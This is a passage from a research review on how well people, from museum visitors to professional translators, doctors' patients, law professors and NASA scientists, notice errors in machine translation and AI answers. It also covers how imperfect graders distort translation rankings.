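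Popović's 30% is based on words and this 22% on segments, which are usually about a sentence long, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Martindale and colleagues also chose systems that they expected to make many fluent errors, and labelled a translation inadequate if it scored below average for its raters. The raters in both studies knew the source language, which may have helped them recognise a foreign phrase behind a clumsy translation. Readers without that knowledge might miss more.

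If fluency becomes less informative as systems improve, better systems should have a larger share of believable errors. The results from these three systems are inconclusive. The Arabic system, the best of the three on an automatic measure, had the largest share, at 26%, but the Korean system, the weakest, had a larger share than the Farsi one, 22% against 19%.

### Misunderstandings in conversation

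People who talk through a translation system can ask each other questions, which should help them find errors. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, tested this with 19 pairs who chatted through Google Translate while acting out scenes about housing and work. One person in each pair wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog, and each saw their partner's messages only in translation. Robertson and Díaz showed them the originals afterwards and asked what they had understood.

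In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about training with an adrenaline injector. The man playing the nanny read the message in Igbo and thought the child was stubborn. He replied that he could handle them. The parent took this as an answer about the allergy and moved on. At the start of his interview, the man said he had understood everything. He realised his mistake only when he saw the transcript.

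His reply made sense to the parent, just as the mistranslation had made sense to him. Participants often took a smooth conversation as proof that the translations were accurate, but a conversation can go smoothly even when both people have misunderstood each other. They rarely asked for clarification when a message confused them. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which people ignored the confusing part, 21 in which they guessed at the meaning and 20 in which they asked. The counts are rough because they depend on what participants mentioned in the interviews.

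Readers also blamed each other for the system's mistakes. An Igbo speaker playing a tenant politely asked when someone could fix the ceiling. The landlord received "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling" and was surprised at the tenant's tone. Another participant saw "Sige po", Tagalog for "okay", left untranslated in an otherwise fluent message and wondered whether it was slang. Something similar may have happened in the museum, since a visitor who knows no Spanish can't easily tell a bad translation from an accurate translation of an odd message.

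Readers now have trouble recognising machine translation, at least in literature. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers correctly identified an excerpt as a human or machine translation in 34 of 60 cases, no better than chance. When they compared two versions of a passage, they thought the version they preferred was the human translation in 28 of 30 comparisons, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine translation. They seem to have judged who made a translation by how much they liked it.

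Serious misunderstandings that nobody noticed were rare in Robertson and Díaz's chats. The participants were acting, and might have taken more care over a real child's allergy. On the other hand, at least one person in every pair knew both languages, which sometimes helped them work out what a bad translation meant. The man playing the nanny could read English well, but his screen did not show the English message.

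### Whether practice helps

Someone who uses a translation system regularly might learn where it tends to fail. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. A mental model here is a user's understanding of what a system does well and badly.

Players heard short passages in French, read a machine translation of each sentence and saw a multiple-choice question about the passage. They could accept each sentence or have it replaced with a professional translation. A language model then answered the question from the final text, so players could not rely on their own general knowledge. Players earned 12 points for a right answer, minus a share for each sentence replaced, so replacing one sentence out of four left nine. They lost six points for a wrong answer. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained an error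 that would lead the language model to a wrong answer unless the player replaced the faulty sentence.

| Knowledge of French | Players | Average change in score from one question to the next | Questions answered correctly | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | −0.002 | 64% | 38.5 |
| Intermediate | 18 | +0.196 | 68% | 40.5 |
| Fluent | 14 | +0.163 | 70% | 57.0 |

Players with basic French got more questions right as the game went on, by about 0.9 percentage points per question, but their scores stayed flat because they paid for more replacements to avoid the penalty. They became more cautious without getting much better at picking out the sentences that needed replacing. This caution is useful when professional translation is cheap, but it doesn't scale to large amounts of text.

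Players most quickly learned to spot incomplete or unnatural sentences and words the system had probably misheard. They had the most trouble using the topic as a clue, although the system did worse on sport than on science. So practice helped most with errors that left some trace in the English or the audio. Even on those, players with basic French improved less than the others.

The comparison between groups needs some care because Han and colleagues adjusted players' ratings of their own French, moving some players up or down according to how closely their judgements of translations matched an automatic quality score. This may have corrected inaccurate self-ratings, but it also means that players could end up in a higher group because they judged translations well. Fluent players scored significantly higher than each of the other groups, while intermediate and basic players did not differ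 significantly. Two-thirds of the players had some on-screen help. The game also showed players the consequences of their choices, which translation apps seldom do in daily use, so people with little knowledge of a language may learn even less outside the game.

### Professional translators without the source

Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, provide the main evidence that people can evaluate translations without seeing the source text. Four professional translators at eBay judged machine translations of travel reviews and customer support pages from English into Brazilian Portuguese, and could read each text in full. They first saw only the Portuguese, then repeated the task a week later with the English beside it.

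The averages were close. On a five-point scale, the translators gave one system 3.7 without the source and 3.8 with it. When they compared two systems, they preferred the same one by a similar margin with and without the source. Picinini and Castilho also classified 325 of the 333 errors, or 98%, as detectable from the Portuguese alone.

Context explains much of this. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room, the wall around a property and a defensive wall, and a system used all three for the Great Wall of China. A reader who sees the whole review will notice the inconsistency. The translators also noticed that a page about buying "as a guest" used "hóspede", a word for a hotel guest. Anyone who reads Portuguese might find that strange on a shopping site, but a translator who knows English can work out the probable original wording.

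The four professional translators differed from the museum visitors in several ways. They knew the source language, even when they couldn't see the source text. They had long experience translating for eBay and were looking for errors, whereas a visitor was trying to find a lost item. They also read entire documents, not single sentences. Experience of the subject alone can help substantially. Picinini and Castilho describe a 2014 study by Schwartz in which a subject expert confidently corrected 87% of machine-translated sentences without the source, and a bilingual check found 96% of those corrections appropriate. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) also cites evidence that people who speak only one language can interpret and revise translations if they have background knowledge or alternative wordings.

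However, similar averages can hide large differences between individual judgements. One translator found 6 errors in the single system's output without the source and 17 with it. Another counted 26 major errors without the source and 15 with it. Without the source, the first had missed problems and the second had judged the text too harshly, and these mistakes partly cancelled out. The task order may also have made the results look more alike, because translators could carry errors they had already found into the second round.

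The eight errors that could be detected only with the source text included a steep mountain ridge translated as "incredible" and the omission of a sentence saying that buyers need an account to bid in an auction. Six of the eight were major. Missing them hardly affects a comparison between two systems, which depends on the total number of errors, but the omission would affect a customer who tried to bid without an account. Picinini and Castilho's method may therefore suit benchmark grading much better than it suits a user deciding whether to act on a particular sentence.

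### Low stakes and selected errors

Participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. The museum visitors could lose only points in a puzzle, and Xiao and colleagues warn that such a task may not reflect how people make decisions when errors have consequences. People might read medical instructions more carefully, but reading carefully would not have revealed an error that Deng and colleagues cite from earlier research. Google Translate turned an instruction to stop taking a kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to a doctor into Chinese that told the patient to keep taking it.

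The researchers also chose or constructed many of the errors. Half of the museum messages had faulty translations, as did at least 11 of the 16 passages in Han and colleagues' game. So the results indicate how readers respond to errors, but can't be used to estimate how often readers go wrong in ordinary use. Frequent errors may also have made participants more watchful than people using a system that is nearly always right.

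In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) studied a task closer to real work. They recruited 26 analysts at a US intelligence agency who regularly used machine translation to sort documents in languages they knew barely or not at all. The analysts read translated comments from Persian news sites and decided which were relevant to questions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. The translation systems produced the errors themselves, although the researchers picked conversations that contained some misleading translations.

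The 12 analysts who worked with a single neural system correctly identified whom a comment was about nearly 80% of the time, and whether it was favourable or hostile about 70% of the time. Their accuracy in judging favourable or hostile differed by only 4.8 percentage points between reasonable translations and potentially misleading ones. Short, informal comments may be hard to interpret even when translated well, and the analysts could sometimes use the rest of the conversation to make up for a bad translation.

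A human translator normally translates the comments that the analysts mark as relevant. If a misleading translation makes a useless comment look important, some time is wasted before the translator discovers the mistake. But if it makes an important comment look useless, the analyst discards the comment and the translator never sees it.

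## Medicine, law, programming and science: what expertise does and does not add

The museum visitors could understand only one of the two texts they needed to compare. People who ask an AI system about a headache, a lease or a chemistry problem understand the question and can read every word of the answer. They often know something about the subject and can look up more. The experiments in this section test how much these advantages help, and whether experts do better.

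### Medical answers rated by the public

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians then rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their ratings, 56% of the AI answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

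One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor on HealthTap said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The caution makes the answer sound responsible, and a patient who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to doubt it.

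Shekar and colleagues recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments. In the main one, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer written by | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants accepted 87% of the answers that the physicians had rated low in accuracy, only eight percentage points less than for the answers the physicians had endorsed. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as answers written by doctors.

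The 87% is not quite a false approval rate, because "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" went into the low group, although nobody had rejected it. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other physicians who judged the AI and HealthTap answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers clearly lower. Some of the disagreement between the physicians and the public may therefore come from the physicians' distrust of AI.

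The comparison with doctors is also weaker evidence in GPT-3's favor than it seems, because some of the doctors' answers were hasty and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers. The small gap between the two groups of GPT-3 answers is better evidence that readers had trouble judging accuracy, since the same model wrote both.

### What people achieve with a medical chatbot

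People who use a chatbot have to describe their problem before they can judge an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose what to do on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice.

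Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had independently listed the relevant conditions.

The models did very well at naming a relevant condition when they received the full scenario, but the participants' final answers often did not include one.

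| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to rely on what participants told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also sometimes misread what people wrote. Knowing which symptoms matter takes medical knowledge, which is one reason doctors ask questions instead of waiting for patients to tell them everything.

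Participants then lost at least another 34 points by leaving out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Random picks from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five points. The comparison is rough, because participants could also list conditions that the model hadn't suggested.

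Poor selection was therefore a bigger problem than missing information. It includes both accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones. A user who becomes more suspicious of everything the model says may accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones.

Two participants described nearly identical symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second is ordinary advice for a bad headache, and the person who received it did not see the other answer. Some users managed to test or correct the model. One held back a symptom and later used it to check the suggested conditions. Two others, asked to explain their decisions, treated the model as if it were a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

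The control group mostly used search engines and trusted websites, especially the National Health Service's. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and about 43% of all choices were right. The models on their own were right about what to do only 56.3% of the time, so users who followed their advice exactly would still have made many mistakes.

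Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to act as patients with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A model prompted to act without medical knowledge probably still uses some. Developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate how well the public will use it.

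Some medical training may make these systems more useful. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model gave the right diagnosis, while none of those without it did.

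So most of the students who got that case right probably could not have diagnosed it alone. They accepted a correct answer, which doesn't show that they would have rejected a wrong one. The trial also used different cases from Bean and colleagues' experiment, so training may not explain all of the difference between the students and the public.

### Legal advice from a hidden source

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked whether people would act on legal advice from ChatGPT-4o. They wrote 18 problems in UK traffic, planning and property law, based on Reddit questions. ChatGPT and three specialist lawyers answered each type of problem, and members of the public rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

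Fifty people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 people who knew the source gave ChatGPT 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, but the difference was not significant.

In a third experiment, 110 people tried to work out who had written each piece of advice. Their average AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study scored about the same when they tried to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the tasks are different, because someone could recognise ChatGPT's style without knowing whether its legal advice was correct.

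Length and ease of reading don't explain the preference. ChatGPT's advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

They didn't check the accuracy of the advice either, so the preference for ChatGPT is not evidence of error. But some of its advice conflicted with the lawyers'. One person asked about a ticket their father had received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name as if it belonged to a real statute and described an offence of obstructing the road. The traffic lawyer thought the ticket must refer to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with breaking traffic orders for particular roads. Both answers cite a section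 of a law and sound competent.

Another person wanted to build a metal fence, but the council had insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height rules normally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, although the rules are stricter for listed buildings and in protected areas. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up the metal fence and never find out that they were entitled to build it.

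### Programs that a user can run

Someone who asks for a program can run it and see what happens, a check that patients and tenants lack. This catches many errors even if the user knows nothing about code, but it tests only the cases the user thinks to try.

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system for a program to total the month's sales. The owner tests it on three days already added up by hand, and the totals match. If the program skips refunds and those days had none, the owner will approve a faulty program despite a sensible check. A programmer would be more likely to test a refund, or might notice the mistake in the code.

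Choosing good tests takes some of the same knowledge as writing the program, much as choosing which symptoms to mention takes medical knowledge. Few users would think of as many tests as Wen and colleagues ran on each program. But the shop owner knows things about the business that a programmer may not, such as how the shop records a deposit or a gift card, and so is better able to recognize some errors in business software.

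### Looking things up

Rein and colleagues assembled GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later.

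Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, and k is the share of answers they did know, then:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. The formula is crude, because a tempting wrong option can make people score lower than they would by guessing. Still, half an hour of searching helped the non-experts very little.

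In a sample question from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a public leaderboard, the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let someone clearly tell apart two quantum states that last about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The solution uses the uncertainty principle, which implies that the shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is. Dividing the reduced Planck constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds, by the shorter lifetime gives an energy uncertainty of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. All of this is on the web, but the question never mentions the uncertainty principle, so a non-expert would have to work out that they should search for it.

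The experts wrote GPQA's questions to be hard to answer by searching, so the 34% does not apply to ordinary questions. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group did better with search engines and health websites than other participants did with chatbots. The study's scenarios described common conditions in everyday language, which gave the control group useful words to search for. Searching can work well when an expert has already written a page for people with the same question.

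GPQA also measures how well people answer questions, which may be harder than checking an answer. The difference is smaller than it would be for open questions, because GPQA is multiple-choice and the right answer is already on the page. But the non-experts did not have a model's working to examine, which might have helped or misled them depending on its quality.

Models have become much better at these questions than the people who took the test. The usual test for models is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. By 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because scores were so high. The human scores come from the full set, so they are not directly comparable with the models'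 Diamond scores.

A score of 95.45% leaves about nine wrong answers. A non-expert who overrode the model whenever they disagreed with it would almost certainly introduce far more errors than they removed. They would do better to accept every answer, though they would then approve all the wrong ones too. Even someone with a PhD in the field may not be able to identify those errors, since experts got many questions wrong on the full set.

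### Law professors who preferred AI answers

Bean and colleagues cite two medical studies in which experts working with AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that expertise is not a reliable safeguard. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and physicians diagnosed cases only slightly better with a language model. The experts evidently did not follow some of the good advice they received, so they can lose accuracy by rejecting correct outputs as well as by accepting wrong ones.

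In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors of contract law from 14 American law schools wrote questions that first-year students might ask and answered a selection of each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the professors' casebook, answered the same questions. Both were among the leading systems when the experiment took place in August 2025.

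The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would prefer to give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. When the choice was between a professor's answer and an AI answer, they chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time. All 16 judges chose the AI answers more often than not. The most successful professor's answers were chosen in 51.15% of comparisons, roughly a tie with the models, and the least successful professor's in 2.96%.

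There are reasons to think the AI answers were often better, though the result could also mean that fluent writing fooled the professors judging them. The judges flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of the answers written by professors. The models also did about as well on questions about the content of a case or statute as on questions of policy. If style had been their main advantage, we might expect them to have done better on the policy questions, where there was no definite answer to get wrong.

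Salinas and colleagues also tried to predict the winners from features of the writing, including length, structure, confident wording and references to legal authorities. The AI answers won more often than these features predicted. Answers that were longer or harder to read tended to win. Members of the public in Schneiders and colleagues' study likewise preferred ChatGPT's harder-to-read prose. The professors who wrote the best answers were no more likely than the others to choose a human answer, so there was no sign that the strongest lawyers saw flaws their colleagues missed.

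However, the professors did no research and aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer, to imitate a conversation in office hours, so the answers were not their best work. A model can write a well-organised paragraph under those conditions much more easily than a person can.

The study also has no reference labels for correctness. If a professor missed an error in an AI answer, that answer could win the comparison and not be flagged as harmful, so Salinas and colleagues' figures can't give a false approval rate. To measure one, they would have needed to plant errors in some answers or have other experts check each answer against the law. However, these were introductory questions in the judges' own subject, so the AI's results seem more likely to reflect better answers than widespread missed errors.

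### Errors that experts did not look for

Scientists should be especially hard to fool about papers they wrote themselves. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center to choose three of their own papers and write 12 questions about them. The participants had 10 to 45 years of research experience. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model that is now well out of date, answered the questions from the text of the papers.

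The scientists commented aloud as they read the answers for the first time, and all ten found mistakes in the content. When one asked what a diffractive optic is, the system said that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real optical processes, but diffraction, which is how the device works, is missing from the list. The same scientist asked how such optics are made and got a mostly true account of their properties and uses, which didn't answer the question.

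Martin-Boyle and colleagues found a similar difference between experts and non-experts while developing their list of error types. They had two domain experts and a language technology specialist comment on 68 answers. One expert noticed that an answer about testing a microphone array had left out the main initial test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving it. The language technology specialist reasonably criticized the answer for lacking detail and important information, but did not identify what was missing or why it mattered.

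The NASA scientists were much less thorough with references. Only one of the ten deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a problem by chance, because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. The others knew enough to check the references and had the papers to hand, but they concentrated on the science.

In the second part of each session, the scientists reread the answers using a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. According to the paper's summary table, eight of them found invented citation details at this stage, although the text names only five. Either way, several found errors they had missed on the first reading. The checklist was probably the reason, but rereading alone might have helped, and no comparison group reread the answers without the list. The scientists found the checklist tiring.

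Non-scientists could have found many of these errors. In the earlier set of 68 answers, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. A non-expert with the papers open could have caught both, but would probably have missed the omission of the word "diffraction".

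## How the skill of graders changes translation scores

A translation system's score depends on how good its translations are and how many of its mistakes the graders notice. If they notice a larger share of the better system's mistakes, the worse system can score higher.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

Let *a* be the probability that a system's output is right. A grader accepts right outputs at a rate *t* and wrong ones at a rate *f*, which is the false approval rate. The share of all outputs that the grader approves is then:

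approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

For a perfect grader, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so approval equals *a*. Suppose instead that graders accept 90% of the right outputs from each of two hypothetical systems. System A makes fairly obvious errors, and the graders accept 30% of them. System B makes more errors, but they are more fluent, and the graders accept 60% of them.

| | Outputs that are right | Wrong outputs accepted | Approval |
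|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 30% | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 72% |
| System B | 65% | 60% | 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 79.5% |

System B is five points worse but scores 7.5 points higher. It would outscore System A if graders accepted more than about 39% of its errors, so a much smaller difference in fluency could also reverse the ranking.

If the graders missed the same share of both systems' errors, the systems would keep their order but the gap between them would shrink. A true difference of five points would be multiplied by (*t* − *f*), so A would lead by three points with *f* at 30% for both systems, and by only 1.5 with *f* at 60%.

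Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

a = (approval − f) ÷ (t − f)

For System B this is (0.795 − 0.60) ÷ 0.30, or 65%. The correction requires knowing *t* and *f*, so experts must check a sample of outputs and compare their verdicts with the graders'. They need a sample from each system, because *f* depends on the kind of errors a system makes as well as on the grader. Applying System A's rates to System B would give an accuracy of 82.5%, which is further from the true 65% than the uncorrected 79.5%.

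These samples need to be larger as systems improve, because only wrong outputs provide information about *f*. If a system is right 98% of the time, experts have to check about 1,000 outputs to find 20 wrong ones. An estimate of *f* from 20 cases has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when *f* is 60%.

A small difference between *t* and *f* also magnifies every other error, because the correction divides by that difference. The invented reader who approved whatever was fluent accepted 99% of a new system's right outputs and 97% of its wrong ones. Dividing by 0.02 turns a one-point error in measured approval into a 50-point error in estimated accuracy. When *t* equals *f*, the grader approves the same share of outputs however many are right, so approval carries no information about accuracy and the correction divides by zero.

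Hiring more graders doesn't necessarily help. If three graders miss the same 60% of System B's errors, a majority vote misses them too. If graders make mistakes independently, a majority vote misses fewer errors than a single grader, but only if each grader catches more than half of them. When three independent graders each accept 30% of wrong outputs, their majority vote accepts 21.6%. When each accepts 60%, the majority vote accepts 64.8%. A hundred people who know no Spanish might agree closely about a fluent mistranslation, and it would be easy to mistake their agreement for reliability.

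### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Much of the evidence about translation graders comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition between translation systems. Its graders have usually scored translations on a scale. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argued in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that it is better to have graders write down the errors they notice, because any such score depends on those errors.

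Freitag and colleagues used the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. A grader highlights each error in a passage, gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and rates its severity. In their version, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a matter of taste nothing. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. The points add up to the passage's score, so lower is better. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings while still separating the systems.

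The museum puzzle includes the line "Write letters and signs of many languages". A translator would probably mark "write" as a major accuracy error, for 5 points. A grader who didn't know the Spanish verb might mark only the abrupt phrasing, for 1 point. MQM shows this disagreement because it records which words each grader marked, but it can't record an error that the grader overlooked.

Graders can therefore rank the worse system higher here too. Suppose one system makes 60 major errors and graders find 70% of them, while another makes 80 and they find 50%. The graders will count 42 errors for the better system and 40 for the worse one.

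MQM takes a lot of skilled labour. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker successor, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which graders mark major and minor errors without categorising them and then choose a score from 0 to 100. The marked errors guide the score, but it is again the grader's own judgement.

### Professionals and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators regrade entries from the 2020 WMT competition, covering 1,418 passages from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. The ten entries for each language pair included human translations, but the graders did not know which ones they were. Six professionals per language pair marked errors under MQM. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers scored the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, so their scores can be compared directly.

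| English to German | Crowd workers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human translation P | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-scoring machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-scoring machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers' average scores span less than half a point, while the professionals' span 1.84 points. The formula predicts this narrow spread for graders who overlook many errors. The crowd workers also ranked one human translation below two machine systems, whereas the professionals ranked all three human translations at the top. For Chinese to English, the professionals again ranked the human translations at the top, but the crowd workers ranked a machine system first and the two human translations second and seventh.

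The professionals who marked errors under MQM also ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Professionals using a simple scale did the same, so who did the grading seems to have mattered more for this result than whether they marked errors. The comparison is imperfect because each passage received three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. Extra ratings make averages steadier, but they would not explain why the professionals saw much larger differences.

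The competition's official rankings, by contrast, placed the three human translations into German first, fourth and tenth out of ten, and the only human translation into English that they scored came last of nine. Inexperienced graders explain only part of the difference. Crowd workers graded the English translations, but a mixture of researchers and translators graded the German ones. On average, the official ratings covered fewer than half of the German passages, and different systems were rated on different documents. The crowd workers compared the English translations with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, which can penalise a good translation for being worded differently.

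### The dispute over human parity

These results are relevant to a dispute over whether machine translation had reached "human parity", meaning that it was as good as human translation. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed parity for Chinese-to-English news. Critics, including Toral and colleagues and Läubli and colleagues, replied that professional translators could still tell human and machine translations apart when crowd workers could not.

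Claims of parity often rest on graders finding no clear difference, which is good evidence only if they would have noticed one. When *t* and *f* are close together, even a large gap in quality can produce a difference in ratings too small to distinguish from random variation. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study found a gap that less skilled or less careful grading had hidden, which is strong evidence against parity for the systems of 2020.

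Professionals no longer always prefer human translations to those of current systems. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators grade ten English-to-Japanese translations of 97 passages from the 2025 competition, one by a professional and nine by machines. The graders scored Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, a specialised translation system, above the human translation in all four versions of the experiment.

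The versions differed in how many translations graders saw at once. When they saw one at a time, the human translation came fifth, with 75.5 points against 80.4 for Gemini. When they saw three or four together, it came third, and with four the gap to Gemini was only 1.4 points. The human translator's rank therefore depended partly on how many translations were shown together. One translator's work on 97 passages is also not enough to show whether machines have overtaken human translators in general.

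### How many errors do experts find?

Professional graders miss errors too. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Russian technology company Yandex, measured how often different graders noticed the same errors in English-to-Russian translations. It used 300 English passages from the 2024 and 2025 WMT competitions, each with two translations. The 600 translations came from 14 sources, mostly AI systems but also human translators. The study favoured difficult passages whose two translations differed in quality. The translations still averaged 9.3 out of 10, so most of the errors were subtle.

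Three groups of people had marked errors in these translations:

- Experts were professional translators who had passed a selection test and an interview.
- Assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no required translation training or experience. They received the same instructions as the experts.
- WMT annotators had graded the translations for the original competitions, using ESA.

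Popov and colleagues also built ORBIT-MC, a model judge in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark errors and Claude merges their reports.

Three experts marked every translation. Popov and colleagues used two experts' marks as reference labels, then compared the marks of the third expert and every other grader with each set in turn. A grader counted as finding an error if one of their marks overlapped the reference expert's by at least one character.

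| Grader | Major errors found | All errors found | Grader's marks that matched an expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 65.3% | 46.8% | 44.3% |
| Assessor, seeing both translations | 55.7% | 39.3% | 47.1% |
| Assessor, seeing one translation at a time | 49.8% | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| WMT annotator | 26.6% | 12.3% | 61.9% |
| ORBIT-MC | 82.0% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

Assessors who know both languages well had far more relevant knowledge than the museum visitors, but they still found 10 to 15 percentage points fewer major errors than the experts, so fluency in both languages evidently isn't enough to make someone an expert grader. Some of the gap may be due to time, since experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each passage and assessors spent five. Assessors did better when they saw both translations, perhaps because differences between them drew attention to words that would otherwise look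 fine.

The WMT annotators' 26.6% seems to reflect haste rather than low skill, and skilled people in a hurry can evidently miss more errors than less skilled people who take their time. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 competition used professional annotators, with ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people graded. The English-to-Russian annotators spent about 68 seconds on a passage. ESA also requires less detail than the experts' protocol, which has five levels of severity. Nearly 62% of the errors that WMT annotators marked matched an expert's, the highest share in the table, so they seem to have marked the clearest errors and moved on.

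### An uncertain reference

The experts found fewer than half of the errors that other experts had marked. Some of this is a difference of taste, since more than half of the marks concerned fluency and about a fifth concerned mistranslation. Agreement was better on major errors, at 65.3%, but that figure counts an error as found even if the second expert thought it trivial. When Popov and colleagues counted an error as found only if the second expert rated its severity at least three out of five, the figure fell to 54.0%.

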